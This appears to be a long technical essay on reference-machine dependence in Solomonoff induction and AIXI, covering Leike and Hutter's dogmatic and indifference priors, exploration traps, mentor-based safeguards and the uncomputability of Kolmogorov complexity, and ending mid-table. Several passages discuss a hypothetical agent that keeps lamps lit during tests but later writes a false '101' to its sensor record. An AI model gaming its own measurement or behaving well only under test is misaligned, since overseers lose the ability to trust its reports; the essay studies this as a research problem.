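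The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved. But even if the intended account is the shortest, that ranking depends on the machine, because the intended account is shorter than the reversed one by at most c bits. Penalizing running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs stay close to the minimum under two such measures, although for two of the three pairs the planner needs access to the reward function's code.

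Another suggestion was to use what people say about themselves. Someone who says "if I were more rational, I would be exercising" seems to be identifying part of their behaviour as a mistake. But speech is also behaviour, and the degenerate accounts reproduce it too. To treat the remark as evidence about wants, we have to assume that people often describe their wants correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption and hope that a few simple ones will be enough. A defender of the theorem estimated that two bits would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but expected others nearly as bad to replace them until the added information amounted to specifying the intended pair by hand.

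Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's decision process. In their example, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a very confident bet from her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want Bob to win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. She calls either way, but a program that estimates her chances from the cards differs from one that estimates them from Bob's manner. We can tell which program she is running only if we know which of its variables stand for the cards and which for Bob's behaviour. In a human brain, finding that out requires another bridge rule.

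## Leike and Hutter's bad priors for AIXI

The convergence theorems concern what an agent actually observes. An agent that chooses its own actions also has to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and it may never test those predictions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that on a badly chosen reference machine, Hutter's idealised agent AIXI will stick to almost any course of action, however poor, and no amount of experience will correct it. They don't discuss bridge rules, and AIXI needs no value bridge because its goal is a reward that arrives with its percepts. But AIXI and the lamp-keeping agent both keep their reference machine's bias forever, and comparing them shows which biases an agent could remove by experimenting.

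### The mixture and the mixing lemma

AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of every percept, given all the actions and percepts so far. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses the mixture

ξ = Σ w_ν × ν,

summed over every computable environment ν (strictly, over a slightly larger class). Each environment has a positive weight w_ν, and the weights add up to at most one. With w_ν = 2^(−K(ν)), ξ is the universal prior for an agent that acts as well as observes.

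A policy specifies an action for every possible history. Its value is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value under ξ.

Leike and Hutter's main tool is a short lemma. Take a universal mixture ξ, any environment ρ from the same class, and two fractions q and q′ that add up to at most one, with q above zero. Then

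ξ′ = qξ + q′ρ

is also a universal mixture. Each environment keeps a positive weight, namely q times its old one, and ρ gains q′. We can therefore give 99.9 per cent of the weight to any computable environment we like, and the result still counts as universal. The rigged machine R, which had a one-bit code for a favourite bridge, did the same to bridges, with q and q′ both equal to one half.

### A prior that makes all actions equal

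The first bad prior works on an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter define a machine that first reads m random bits and uses them as a key. For example, if the key's third bit is 1, the machine flips the agent's third action before passing it to the environment. Otherwise, it passes the action on unchanged.

Whatever the agent does at a given step, the environment receives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent's predictions for the first m percepts therefore don't depend on its actions. The agent can't learn from experience how the machine will treat its next action, because the machine uses each bit of the key only once. Every policy therefore has the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior. With more than two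 actions, the machine shifts each action along a circular list by a random amount.

### A prior that enforces a policy

The second construction, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow any computable policy π. It adds a threat to the mixture, in the form of an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays a reward of zero forever, a condition Leike and Hutter call hell. Since a program can check whether the agent is following π, the lemma applies, and

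ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is a universal mixture for any small positive ε. The initial odds are 1/ε to one in favour of the threat.

ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π, so the percepts don't change the odds between them. The threat keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total weight, and the ordinary mixture keeps ε/(1 + ε).

Now compare the agent's options. If it continues to follow π, both parts of the mixture promise the same value, V. If it deviates, the threat promises nothing and the ordinary mixture can promise at most 1, so the deviation is worth at most

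ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore obeys π whenever V exceeds ε, and deviates only when it expects almost no reward from obeying.

For example, let π be "always press the left button", and let ε be 1/1024. Suppose the expected value under the ordinary mixture is 0.2 for the left button and 0.9 for the right. The ordinary mixture has only 1/1025 of the weight, so the right button is worth less than 0.001 to the agent. The agent therefore presses left, and will keep doing so as long as the expected value of pressing left exceeds 1/1024.

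Leike and Hutter also apply the prior to sequence prediction, where AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right and the rest wrong, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior earns an average of one third, while an agent that guesses at random earns one half. If AIXI sees each bit after guessing, it can learn the sequence and still give the wrong answers, because it expects hell for giving the right ones. An agent that cares only about its next reward expects almost nothing from an answer it believes to be wrong, so when π prescribes one, V falls below ε and the agent deviates.

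### Scoring low on one's own scale

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. This average is the policy's value under ξ. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, provided it and the measure use the same reference machine.

With a different reference machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum. An agent that minimises its expected reward gets the lowest possible score. A computable policy can come arbitrarily close to this score, because discounting makes distant steps count for little and a finite table can store what the minimiser would do in the early steps. Given a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI follows it for long enough to score nearly as badly.

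We can also keep AIXI fixed and choose a measure that gives it a low score. If AIXI's first action is to press the left button, we can put 99.9 per cent of the measure's weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is a left press and 1 forever otherwise. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Similarly, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, we can choose a measure that puts its score within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine.

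### How long the interpreters are

The proposals for excluding rigged machines relied on short interpreters, so Leike and Hutter derived upper bounds on the length of the interpreters for their own bad machines. Leike added a third machine in his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U that runs on U itself.

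| Prior | To run the bad machine on U | To run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m bits |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + a constant | 0 bits |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference prior's machine needs a million bits to run U, so a requirement of short interpreters in both directions would exclude it. The dogmatic prior is much harder to exclude. With ε = 1/1024, its machine needs only 10 bits to run U. (The weight of ε/2 in the 2015 proof would make this 11, but the thesis uses a version with a weight of exactly ε.)

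The other direction can also be short, because simple policies have a low K(π). Suppose U is binary lambda calculus, for which Tromp's self-interpreter is 210 bits long, and suppose it takes another 150 bits (an invented figure) to describe the policy "always press left", the number 1/1024 and the threat. The total of 360 bits is less than half the length of Tromp's Brainfuck interpreter, so a limit that admits Brainfuck would also admit this machine.

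Switching from U to the dogmatic machine adds at most ten bad guesses to the error bound for pure prediction, but it can determine everything AIXI does. Leike and Hutter state that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. *Realism about the external world* requires its theory's predictions to be the same on every machine. Applying that requirement to AIXI would leave it with hardly any behaviour.

The Gödel prior affects AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl runs only policies whose programs provably never overstate their own value. Leike's machine first spends some time looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and reports an impossibly high value if it finds one. Assuming arithmetic is consistent, it never finds one, so its output always matches U's and every complexity stays the same. But consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so with this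 machine AIXItl can't verify any policy and never acts, even though the complexities haven't changed.

### Exploration and its price

AIXI keeps a dogmatic belief because it never tests the belief. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it calculates to be optimal. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, starts exploring whenever it expects to gain enough information, and continues for about the length of its planning horizon. Under mild conditions on the discounting, its average shortfall from the best possible value goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever reference machine defines the prior.

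Another way to explore is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then draws again. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall also goes to zero. Under his version of the dogmatic prior with ε = 1/1024, an agent that keeps obeying π would take about a thousand draws, on average, to get an ordinary environment and so have a reason to deviate.

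However, exploration can be fatal. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general version of this for agents that learn to act optimally in every computable environment. Such agents have to keep trying everything, so eventually every conceivable event either happens or becomes impossible for them to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. The definition of optimality doesn't penalise either outcome, since all actions are equally good for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

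The danger comes from traps, which are mistakes an agent can't undo. If every environment in the mixture lets the agent recover from its mistakes, and the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages, the ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to act optimally without extra exploration. An eternal hell can't belong to such a mixture. But this excludes the threat by assumption, and a real agent can make irreversible mistakes.

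In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) leave exploration to trusted mentors, such as human operators. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward could be as low as −L, where L is very large. When something new happens, some programs in the agent's mixture predict rewards of −L from then on. If the predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times, with a probability that falls from one in ten at step 1,000 to one in a hundred at step 1,000,000.

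The dogmatic prior needs a rigged machine to make a threat heavy, while Ebtekar and Cohen use an ordinary universal prior and make the threatened loss enormous. They prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent won't cause an event E until a mentor has done so. The constant C depends on the reference machine. If K(E) and C were both 50 bits, L would have to be about 10^30, and each further bit would double it. The agent is also wary of good surprises, so it may never achieve anything that its mentors can't.

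### How recent work treats the result

Some recent papers still overlook this result. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) states that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a positive prior weight. This is false without further conditions, because a dogmatic prior also gives every computable environment a positive weight.

Laurent Orseau proved that even on a well-chosen machine, every Bayesian agent like AIXI fails in some computable environment. Leike's thesis gives a version of the proof. Suppose that a safe action always gives a reward of ½, while an exploratory one leads to a long stretch without reward. At some step, the agent stops exploring for good. Another computable environment is identical up to that step, but from then on the exploratory action gives a reward of 1. In that environment, the agent keeps taking the safe action and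 never discovers the higher reward.

*Quantum AIXI* (2025) lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. If another policy acts differently, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever after the original policy's action at the point where they first differ, and reward 0 forever after the other policy's action. *Quantum AIXI* also calls AIXI self-optimising, but the theorem behind that claim doesn't apply to the class of all computable environments.

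*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. Those principles support weighting environments by 2^(−K), but they don't specify the machine on which to measure K. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as "nearly parameter-free" but acknowledges that objective guarantees of optimality are difficult to prove. The reference machine is itself a parameter, and one that gives a dogmatic prior can determine the agent's whole policy.

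Leike and Hutter's result can be a worse problem for embedded agents, which treat themselves as part of the world they predict. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that someone could choose a reference machine that makes the universal prior dogmatic. An ordinary AIXI with such a prior expects the environment to give it low rewards if it deviates from a particular policy. An embedded agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it may also treat the deviation itself as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make exactly that policy the agent's best response. They regard safe exploration that overcomes such beliefs as an open problem.

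### What carries over to bridge rules

AIXI's dogmatic belief is easy to refute, but AIXI stays biased because it never deviates to test it. If it deviated once and received any reward above zero, the hypothesis behind the threat would lose all its weight, even with a lead of a million bits, because it assigned that percept a probability of zero. No experiment can correct the lamp-keeping agent's bias, because its two value bridges always predict the same result.

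So exploration can repair AIXI if the environment has no traps, but the lamp-keeping agent would have to ask its designers, which raises a similar problem. Suppose the agent averages over the bridges, can light 100 lamps or enter a false "101", and could first get an infallible verdict on which bridge is correct. The verdict would change its choice only if the lamp bridge were correct, and the agent puts the odds against that at about a million to one. The change would gain 100 lamps, so the verdict is worth about one ten-thousandth of a lamp. If asking uses more electricity than that fraction of a lamp does, the agent won't ask. An agent that has picked the record bridge and discarded the other sees no reason to ask.

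Observer bridges can reproduce the dogmatic prior more directly. One bridge might locate the agent in ordinary physics, and another in a simulation whose operators stop all rewards if it deviates from π. Both make the same predictions as long as the agent obeys. With the invented 146-bit advantage used earlier for a simulation, an agent like AIXI would obey whenever it expected a value above about 10^(−44) from doing so. Simulators who punish obedience would take about as many bits to describe, which should cancel much of the threat. Some would remain, because an agent that has obeyed unharmed for a million steps has ruled out simulators who punish obedience from the start, and describing ones who start later can take up to about 20 more bits.

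The indifference prior also has a counterpart for bridges, and rigging a machine to produce it takes only one bit, rather than one for every step of AIXI's life. Suppose a machine reads one bit and then runs the rest of the program on U, swapping the lamp bridge and the record bridge in the output if the bit was 1. Each bridge gets half of its own old weight and half of the other's, so the two have equal weights and the 20-bit lead disappears. An agent that averages would now light the lamps, since a false "101" scores only 50.5.

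Ebtekar and Cohen's safeguard might also work for the lamp-keeping agent if writing to the record is one of its actions. The first false entry would then be a simple, unprecedented event that no mentor would cause, so the agent wouldn't make it if L were large enough. But the record bridge would keep its lead, and the agent would still act on it whenever doing so looked familiar.

### Could anyone choose such a machine by accident?

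A dogmatic prior can affect behaviour without being extreme. If the odds are r to one in favour of the threat, the agent will deviate only if deviating looks more than 1 + r times as good as obeying. At even odds, deviating has to look more than twice as good, and at odds of one to eight, more than 12.5 per cent better.

On an ordinary machine, though, threats have far less prior weight than the ordinary environment. Every universal mixture contains the environment that punishes deviations from π, but its program has to describe π and the punishment as well as the ordinary behaviour. If that takes 60 extra bits (another invented figure), an improvement of one part in 10^18 is enough to make the agent deviate. To reach odds of 1,024 to one in favour of the threat, the machine would have to favour it by 70 bits more than an ordinary machine does, without doing the same for threats against other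 policies. Someone designing a general-purpose language is very unlikely to do this by accident.

A reference machine needs a bias of only 20 or 30 bits to favor a bad bridge rule, and a designer can easily introduce that much by accident. Such a bias is also harder to notice than a dogmatic prior. A test run could expose a dogmatic AIXI, because it would keep pressing the left button even when the right one gave more reward. The lamp-keeping agent might keep the lamps lit throughout its tests and enter its first false number only when that became easier than lighting them.

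## What cannot be computed about a locating cost

Even with an agreed reference machine, the agent would still have to find the shortest program for each bridge. The lamp example used stipulated lengths of 130 bits for bridge A (to the lamps) and 110 bits for bridge B (to the sensor record). K is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm returns the right complexity for every object. An algorithm can find shorter and shorter programs for a bridge, but it can't in general show that it has found the shortest.

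### A program that may yet finish

Suppose the task is to print bridge A's readings for a fixed list of states, which keeps it finite. The obvious method for finding the shortest program that does this is to run every program in order of length and stop at the first one that prints those readings.

The agent then reaches a 90-bit program that is still running after a century. To discard it safely, the agent has to know that the program will never print exactly the right readings. If the program printed them even a million years later, bridge A's locating cost would be 40 bits lower than the agent thought, and the bridge would have about a trillion times the weight.

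Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. Suppose some test could. We could then write a program that takes any program's text as input and uses the test to predict whether that program halts when run on its own text. Our program runs forever if the prediction is "halts", and halts if the prediction is "runs forever". When we run our program on its own text, the test's prediction about it is wrong.

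Setting a deadline doesn't help, because very short programs can run for a very long time. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how many steps a simple Turing machine with n internal states can take before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer for five states is 47,176,870. The rules of a five-state machine fit into about 44 bits, yet the proof had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Many machines are easy to rule out because they fall into repeating loops, as Quanta Magazine's *Turing machines* (2025) explains, but others are not. A comment under Dai's post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* mentions six-state machines (about 56 bits) whose halting depends on notoriously hard unsolved problems in mathematics. Radó's numbers grow faster than any computable function, so no computable formula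 gives a safe deadline for programs of every length.

The halting problem prevents this search from working, and no other method can calculate K either, even one that doesn't run the programs. Vitányi (2020) gives a proof in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* Suppose that a routine of 10,000 bits could calculate K. A slightly longer program could apply the routine to one string after another until it found a string with a K of at least a million, and print that string. The program needs the routine, about 20 bits for the number "one million" and a few instructions, so it might be 10,100 bits long. But no program of fewer than a million bits can print that string, so the routine cannot exist.

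The proof also covers procedures that sometimes return no value. Any procedure that returns only correct values of K can return them for only finitely many objects.

### Bounds that can only fall

The agent can run all programs in parallel to avoid getting stuck on one. At stage t it runs every program of up to t bits for t steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the right readings. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* confirms that this works for conditional complexity, the kind that measures a locating cost. The recorded length never rises. Since lengths are whole numbers, as *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) notes, it must reach the true value after finitely many stages and stay there. K is therefore semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approach it from above.

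The agent can't tell when the bound has reached its final value. If it had a test for this, it could compute K by running the search until the bound passed the test. It also can't fix a sufficient number of stages in advance. Vitányi shows that, whatever number it chooses, infinitely many objects will still have bounds that are too high.

Short programs are scarce, so few strings can be compressed much. If bridge A's readings came from coin tosses, the agent could use the standard bound in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to be 99.9 per cent sure that no program producing them was more than ten bits shorter than the readings themselves. The bound doesn't give this assurance for the actual readings, because they follow a pattern and the agent is looking for the program that best exploits it.

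Vitányi describes another partial remedy, an algorithm that takes an n-bit string and lists roughly n² programs. At least one of them is guaranteed to print the string and to be within a constant of the shortest program that does. For 1,000 bits of readings, the list has about a million programs. The agent still has to find out which of them print the readings, and some may never finish. The constant could also exceed the 20 bits that separate bridges A and B.

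Delahaye and Zenil's experiments suggest another shortcut, estimating a string's complexity from how often small machines print it. Vitányi objects that the theorem linking frequency to complexity has an additive constant, which he expects to be well over 100 bits. The method deals with complexities below about 20 bits, so the constant is probably much larger than the values being estimated.

### How the apparent winner can change

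Suppose the agent searches for shorter programs for both bridges and ranks the bridges by the length of the shortest program it has found so far for each. The table shows an invented history of the search.

| Time | Discovery | Bound for A (bits) | Bound for B (bits) | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The designers' own programs | 190 | 170 | B by 20 |
| Day 12 | A shorter way to recognise a lamp | 150 | 170 | A by 20 |
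| Day 90 | A better landmark for finding the memory | 150 | 140 | B by 10 |
| Year 3 | A shorter routine for counting the lamps | 130 | 140 | A by 10 |
| Year 40 | A very slow program finally prints B's readings | 130 | 110 | B by 20 |

If the agent can either light 100 lamps or enter a false "101", it lights the lamps when A is ahead and enters "101" when B is ahead, whether it picks one bridge or averages over both. Its policy changes four times in 40 years, although it has learned nothing about the building or its designers' wishes. After year 40 both bounds are exact, so neither will change again, but the agent cannot know this.

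Better bounds don't always give a better ranking. On day 12 the bound for A moved 40 bits closer to the true value, and the ranking went from right to wrong. The ranking depends on the difference between the two bounds, which can rise or fall as both bounds fall.

A quantity of this kind is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's estimates converge to it but may move away from it along the way. The difference between two locating costs isn't semicomputable. If one bridge is fixed, its cost is a constant. An algorithm that could approach the difference from below for every choice of the other bridge could then also approach the other bridge's cost from below. Together with the bounds from above, this would make that cost computable, which it isn't. The same argument with the bridges exchanged rules out an approach from above.

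We can put an upper limit on how many times the ranking of A and B changes. Each change requires one of their bounds to fall by at least one bit, so bounds that start at 190 and 170 bits allow at most 360 changes. But the agent can't use this limit to recognise the last change. To be sure that B has the lower locating cost, it would need a proof that no program of 110 bits or fewer prints A's readings.

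### Chaitin's limit on proofs

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for any consistent formal system of the usual kind, with axioms and proofs that a program can check, there is a number L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above L. All but finitely many strings do have a complexity above L.

*Surprises in Logic* (Baez, 2016) explains the proof using a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, then prints that string. The program has to contain a proof checker and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write. If L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits, so if the search succeeded, the program would print a string that had been proved to need a longer program. So if the system is consistent, the search never succeeds.

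The limit is fairly low. For one version of the programming language Lisp, Baez reports Chaitin's figure of at most N + 2,359 bits, where N is the number of bits needed to encode the axioms. Chaitin's program in *The Limits of Mathematics* gives N + 4,696. A programmer Baez consulted guessed a few thousand bytes for ordinary arithmetic in a language such as Python. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the effect with a made-up limit of 5,000 bits for standard set theory. Nearly all 6,000-bit strings would then have a complexity above the limit, but set theory couldn't prove this for any of them.

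These limits are far above the locating costs of bridges A and B, so Chaitin's theorem doesn't exclude a proof that A needs 130 bits, though it doesn't guarantee one either. A direct proof would have to show that every program shorter than 130 bits either prints something else or never halts. For some machines, set theory can't settle whether they halt. The bbchallenge wiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known example as having 7,910 states in 2016, 432 in August 2025 and 230 in October 2026. The rules of a 230-state machine take about 4,500 bits, and nobody knows whether much shorter examples exist.

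Chaitin's theorem matters more for complete hypotheses about what an agent will observe. Hutter's guesses for the length of a program encoding known physics ranged from 16,000 to 160,000 bits, above most of these estimates of L. An agent could have the shortest possible theory of its observations and still be unable to prove that every rival theory was longer.

Chaitin also suggested that a formal system's complexity measures its power. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports that this interpretation drew much criticism. One difficulty is that L depends on the reference machine. Baez notes that strange choices of language and axioms can make L as large or as small as we like.

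A rigged machine can even make it easy to prove which bridge has the lowest locating cost. The machine R assigns a one-bit code to one chosen bridge and at least two bits to every other, so the proof takes one line. The proof is valid, but it only confirms what the designer built into the machine.

### Bridges with gaps

The fixed list of states made it possible to check a program's output, but a value bridge has to score every state the world-model allows. Suppose a program starts at the front door and searches outwards until it finds a glowing filament. In an infinite world without filaments, it searches forever and never returns a score. An agent that averages over bridges would wait forever for that term of the sum.

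No algorithm can identify the programs that have no such gaps. Sterkenburg gives the standard argument for functions on the natural numbers, and it carries over if we number the states. Suppose an algorithm could list all the gapless bridges as b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on. Define a new bridge g by

g(n) = bₙ(n) + 1.

A program can calculate g for every state, so g should be on the list. But g differs from b₀ on state 0, from b₁ on state 1, and from each bₙ on state n, so there is no such list. There is also no test for gaps, because applying it to every program in turn would let us produce the list.

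Detecting gaps is harder than detecting whether a program halts. The agent can guess that a program never halts and change its answer if the program stops, so it corrects itself at most once. No strategy of guessing and revising settles on the right answer about gaps for every program.

The same difficulty affects the search for shorter programs. Two programs may agree on a million states and differ on the next, so a shorter program that reproduces all of A's listed readings may not be bridge A. The agent can sometimes prove the two equivalent, but no procedure does this in every case. A time limit on every bridge would remove the gaps but would also change some of the costs.

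### A ladder of computability

The prior itself is uncomputable, to a degree that depends on the version. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, work out how closely an algorithm can approximate each version. The universal prior of a string is semicomputable from below. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−program length) for each one that prints the string, so its estimate never falls.

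A prediction is the ratio of two such estimates, so it can rise or fall as more programs finish. Suppose the programs found so far give the observed string x a weight of 0.010, of which 0.006 belongs to programs that print a 1 next. The probability of a 1 is then 60 per cent. A newly finished program that prints x followed by 0 adds 0.006 to the total, and the probability falls to 37.5 per cent. Another program, with a weight of 0.008, prints x followed by 1 and raises it to about 58 per cent. Sterkenburg points out that we know each new estimate of a semicomputable quantity will be at least as accurate as the last, but we have no such guarantee for a limit-computable quantity such as this prediction.

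| Quantity | What an algorithm can do |
|---|---|
| K, including the cost of printing a bridge's readings | Approach it from above |
| Universal prior of a string | Approach it from below |
| Universal prior, rescaled so that probabilities add up to one | Converge, with possible detours |
| Predictions from either version | Converge, with possible detours |
| Difference between two locating costs | Converge, with possible detours |
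| Universal prior without the programs that stop printing | On some machines, not even converge |
| AIXI's choice of action | In general, not even converge |

A bridge's share of the total weight is like a prediction in that the agent has to divide by a total that is still growing. To leave out the programs that eventually stop printing, the agent would have to know which ones print forever. This resembles the problem of gaps, and an agent that tried to restrict its prior to gapless bridges would face it too.

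In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter prove the result for AIXI. They also show that an agent that accepts an almost optimal action is easier to approximate and is limit-computable. The difference matters when two actions have exactly equal value, because the order of their estimated values can keep changing forever. Choosing the bridge with the lower locating cost avoids this problem because locating costs are whole numbers, so even a tie eventually becomes stable. Averaging over bridges gives scores that may not be whole numbers, so the agent may switch forever between two equally good actions, though it loses nothing in the long run.

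### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide

Defenders of the universal prior reply that an ideal can be useful without being computable. Aaronson argues in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that the definition of K gives exact meaning to hundreds of intuitions, such as the claim that most strings have no pattern, even though we can't calculate K for most strings. Several arguments about bridges likewise don't require us to know any locating cost. For example, we can show that the cost of a shared address cancels, or that a lead of D bits means odds of 2^D.

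The number of programs to test is also a more pressing practical problem for the agent than uncomputability. There are about 10^33 programs shorter than 110 bits. Even if every one halted immediately, an agent that tested a trillion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Perfect play in chess is computable but similarly out of reach, and players still find the idea of a best move useful.

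Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer can approximate it. A limit-computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any point to get a preliminary answer. Comparing two bridges by the cost of printing their readings meets this standard.

Sterkenburg doubts that approximating the ideal achieves much. At some point the agent has to stop calculating and act. If a computable rule tells it when to stop, the resulting method is computable and loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. Otherwise, the agent cannot carry out the method. He adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation of the universal prior if we choose a suitable reference machine and limits on the calculation. The advice to approximate the ideal therefore rules out no computable predictor until someone has chosen a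 machine.

I find the reply convincing for general arguments about bridges, but weak as advice to an agent that has to choose between A and B. A chess player who misjudges a move may lose and learn from it. The lamp-keeping agent gets no such correction when its ranking is wrong on day 12, because both bridges continue to predict the same observations.

### Worlds that no program can generate

Dai raises a separate worry about the world rather than the agent's calculations. The universal prior assumes that a computable process, possibly with random inputs, generates the observations. Suppose an alien shows us a box and claims that it correctly answers every question about whether a program halts. We would probably give the claim a small positive probability. The universal prior assigns it zero probability, because no program can do what the alien says the box does.

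Extending the prior to a richer language doesn't remove the problem. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai imagines induction based on a powerful system of logic. By Tarski's theorem, the system can't define truth for its own statements, so the new prior would give zero probability to a box that decides whether they are true. A second argument, which applies to any prior P, concerns the smallest number to which P gives less than some tiny probability. That description is short, so Dai thinks a correct formalisation of simplicity should give the number more weight. One commenter replied that nobody can compute the number from the description, so there is no reason for the prior to favour it. Dai answered that uncomputable physics might let someone build a device that finds the number and shows it to us.

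Other commenters proposed assuming no relevant uncomputable physics, since we would have little hope of coping with it anyway. A critic objected that "give up" isn't a well-defined strategy. Another reply was that a working box would make us revise what we mean by "computable". Sterkenburg describes the claim that nature is computable as hard to evaluate, and it seems odd for a prior meant to leave possibilities open to rule out uncomputable physics before any evidence arrives.

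For the halting box, the zero matters less in practice than it might seem to. We can reproduce all its answers about the first million programs if we know how many of those programs halt, a number that takes about 20 bits to write down. We run the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. A universal predictor would therefore make at most about 20 bad guesses over the million answers, plus a constant for the program that does the counting. It would predict well without accepting the alien's claim about the box. Boxes that answer harder questions may not allow this shortcut.

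Uncomputable physics would also be less of a problem for comparing two bridges than for choosing a world-model. If we let bridge programs look up the world's states without generating them, K(b | w) still makes sense, and any extra bits needed to describe the world are the same for A and B. But an agent that gives such a world zero probability will never adopt a model of it. It will keep translating its goal into computable approximations of the world, even if the lamps depend on something that none of them contains.

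## Whether computable approximations keep the ranking of bridges

An agent that can't compute K has to rank its bridges by something it can compute. It could stop the search for short programs at a time limit, count running time as well as length, or use a simpler language. The rankings these substitutes produce can differ from K's and from each other. In the lamp example, several of them rank bridge A (to the lamps) above bridge B (to the sensor record), although B has the lower locating cost.

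To compare them, we need running times. Suppose A's 130-bit program prints its readings in 1,000 steps. The agent's search found programs of 170, 140 and 110 bits for B. Suppose these take 10^4, 10^9 and 10^15 steps. (All the running times are invented.)

### Charging for time

The simplest substitute stops every program after a fixed number of steps and uses the length of the shortest one that has finished. An algorithm can do this because there are finitely many programs to try and each runs for a limited time. With a limit of a million steps, B's 170-bit program is the only one of its three to finish, so A leads by 40 bits. With a limit of a trillion steps, the 140-bit program also finishes, and A's lead falls to 10 bits. A limit of 10^15 steps or more restores B's 20-bit lead. The definition of K gives no reason to prefer one limit to another.

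Levin's measure Kt replaces the limit with a price:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t(p), over every program p that prints x,

where |p| is the program's length and t(p) is its running time. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit, so 1,000 steps cost about 10 bits and 10^15 steps about 50. A's program comes to 140 bits. B's shortest program comes to 160, and its two faster ones come to 170 and 183. A has overtaken B and leads by 20 bits.

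Unlike the search for K, the search for Kt has a definite end. In phase i, the agent runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps, so a program finishes in that phase exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. The first phase in which some program prints A's readings gives A's Kt, rounded up to a whole number, and no later phase can lower it. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, count the steps in the first k phases as 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2. For k = 140, that is about 4 × 10^44 steps, or roughly 10^25 years at a trillion steps per second. Kt is computable, but the agent can't compute it this way in practice.

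A speed prior applies the same idea to the sum over all programs. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His own prior gives a program that finishes in phase i a weight of about 2^(−i) × 2^(−|p|). Since i already includes the program's length, the length counts twice. Filan and colleagues proposed a variant in which it counts once. Up to a constant factor in Schmidhuber's case, the two priors are

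Schmidhuber: Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t(p)
Filan and colleagues: Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p).

The variant gives the same ranking of the bridges as Kt because one program dominates each sum. Under Schmidhuber's prior, A comes to 2 × 130 + 10 = 270 bits and B to 2 × 110 + 50 = 270 bits. The constant factor is larger than any difference between them, so we can't use the formula to rank them.

| Measure | A (bits) | B (bits) | Leader |
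|---|---|---|---|
| K | 130 | 110 | B by 20 |
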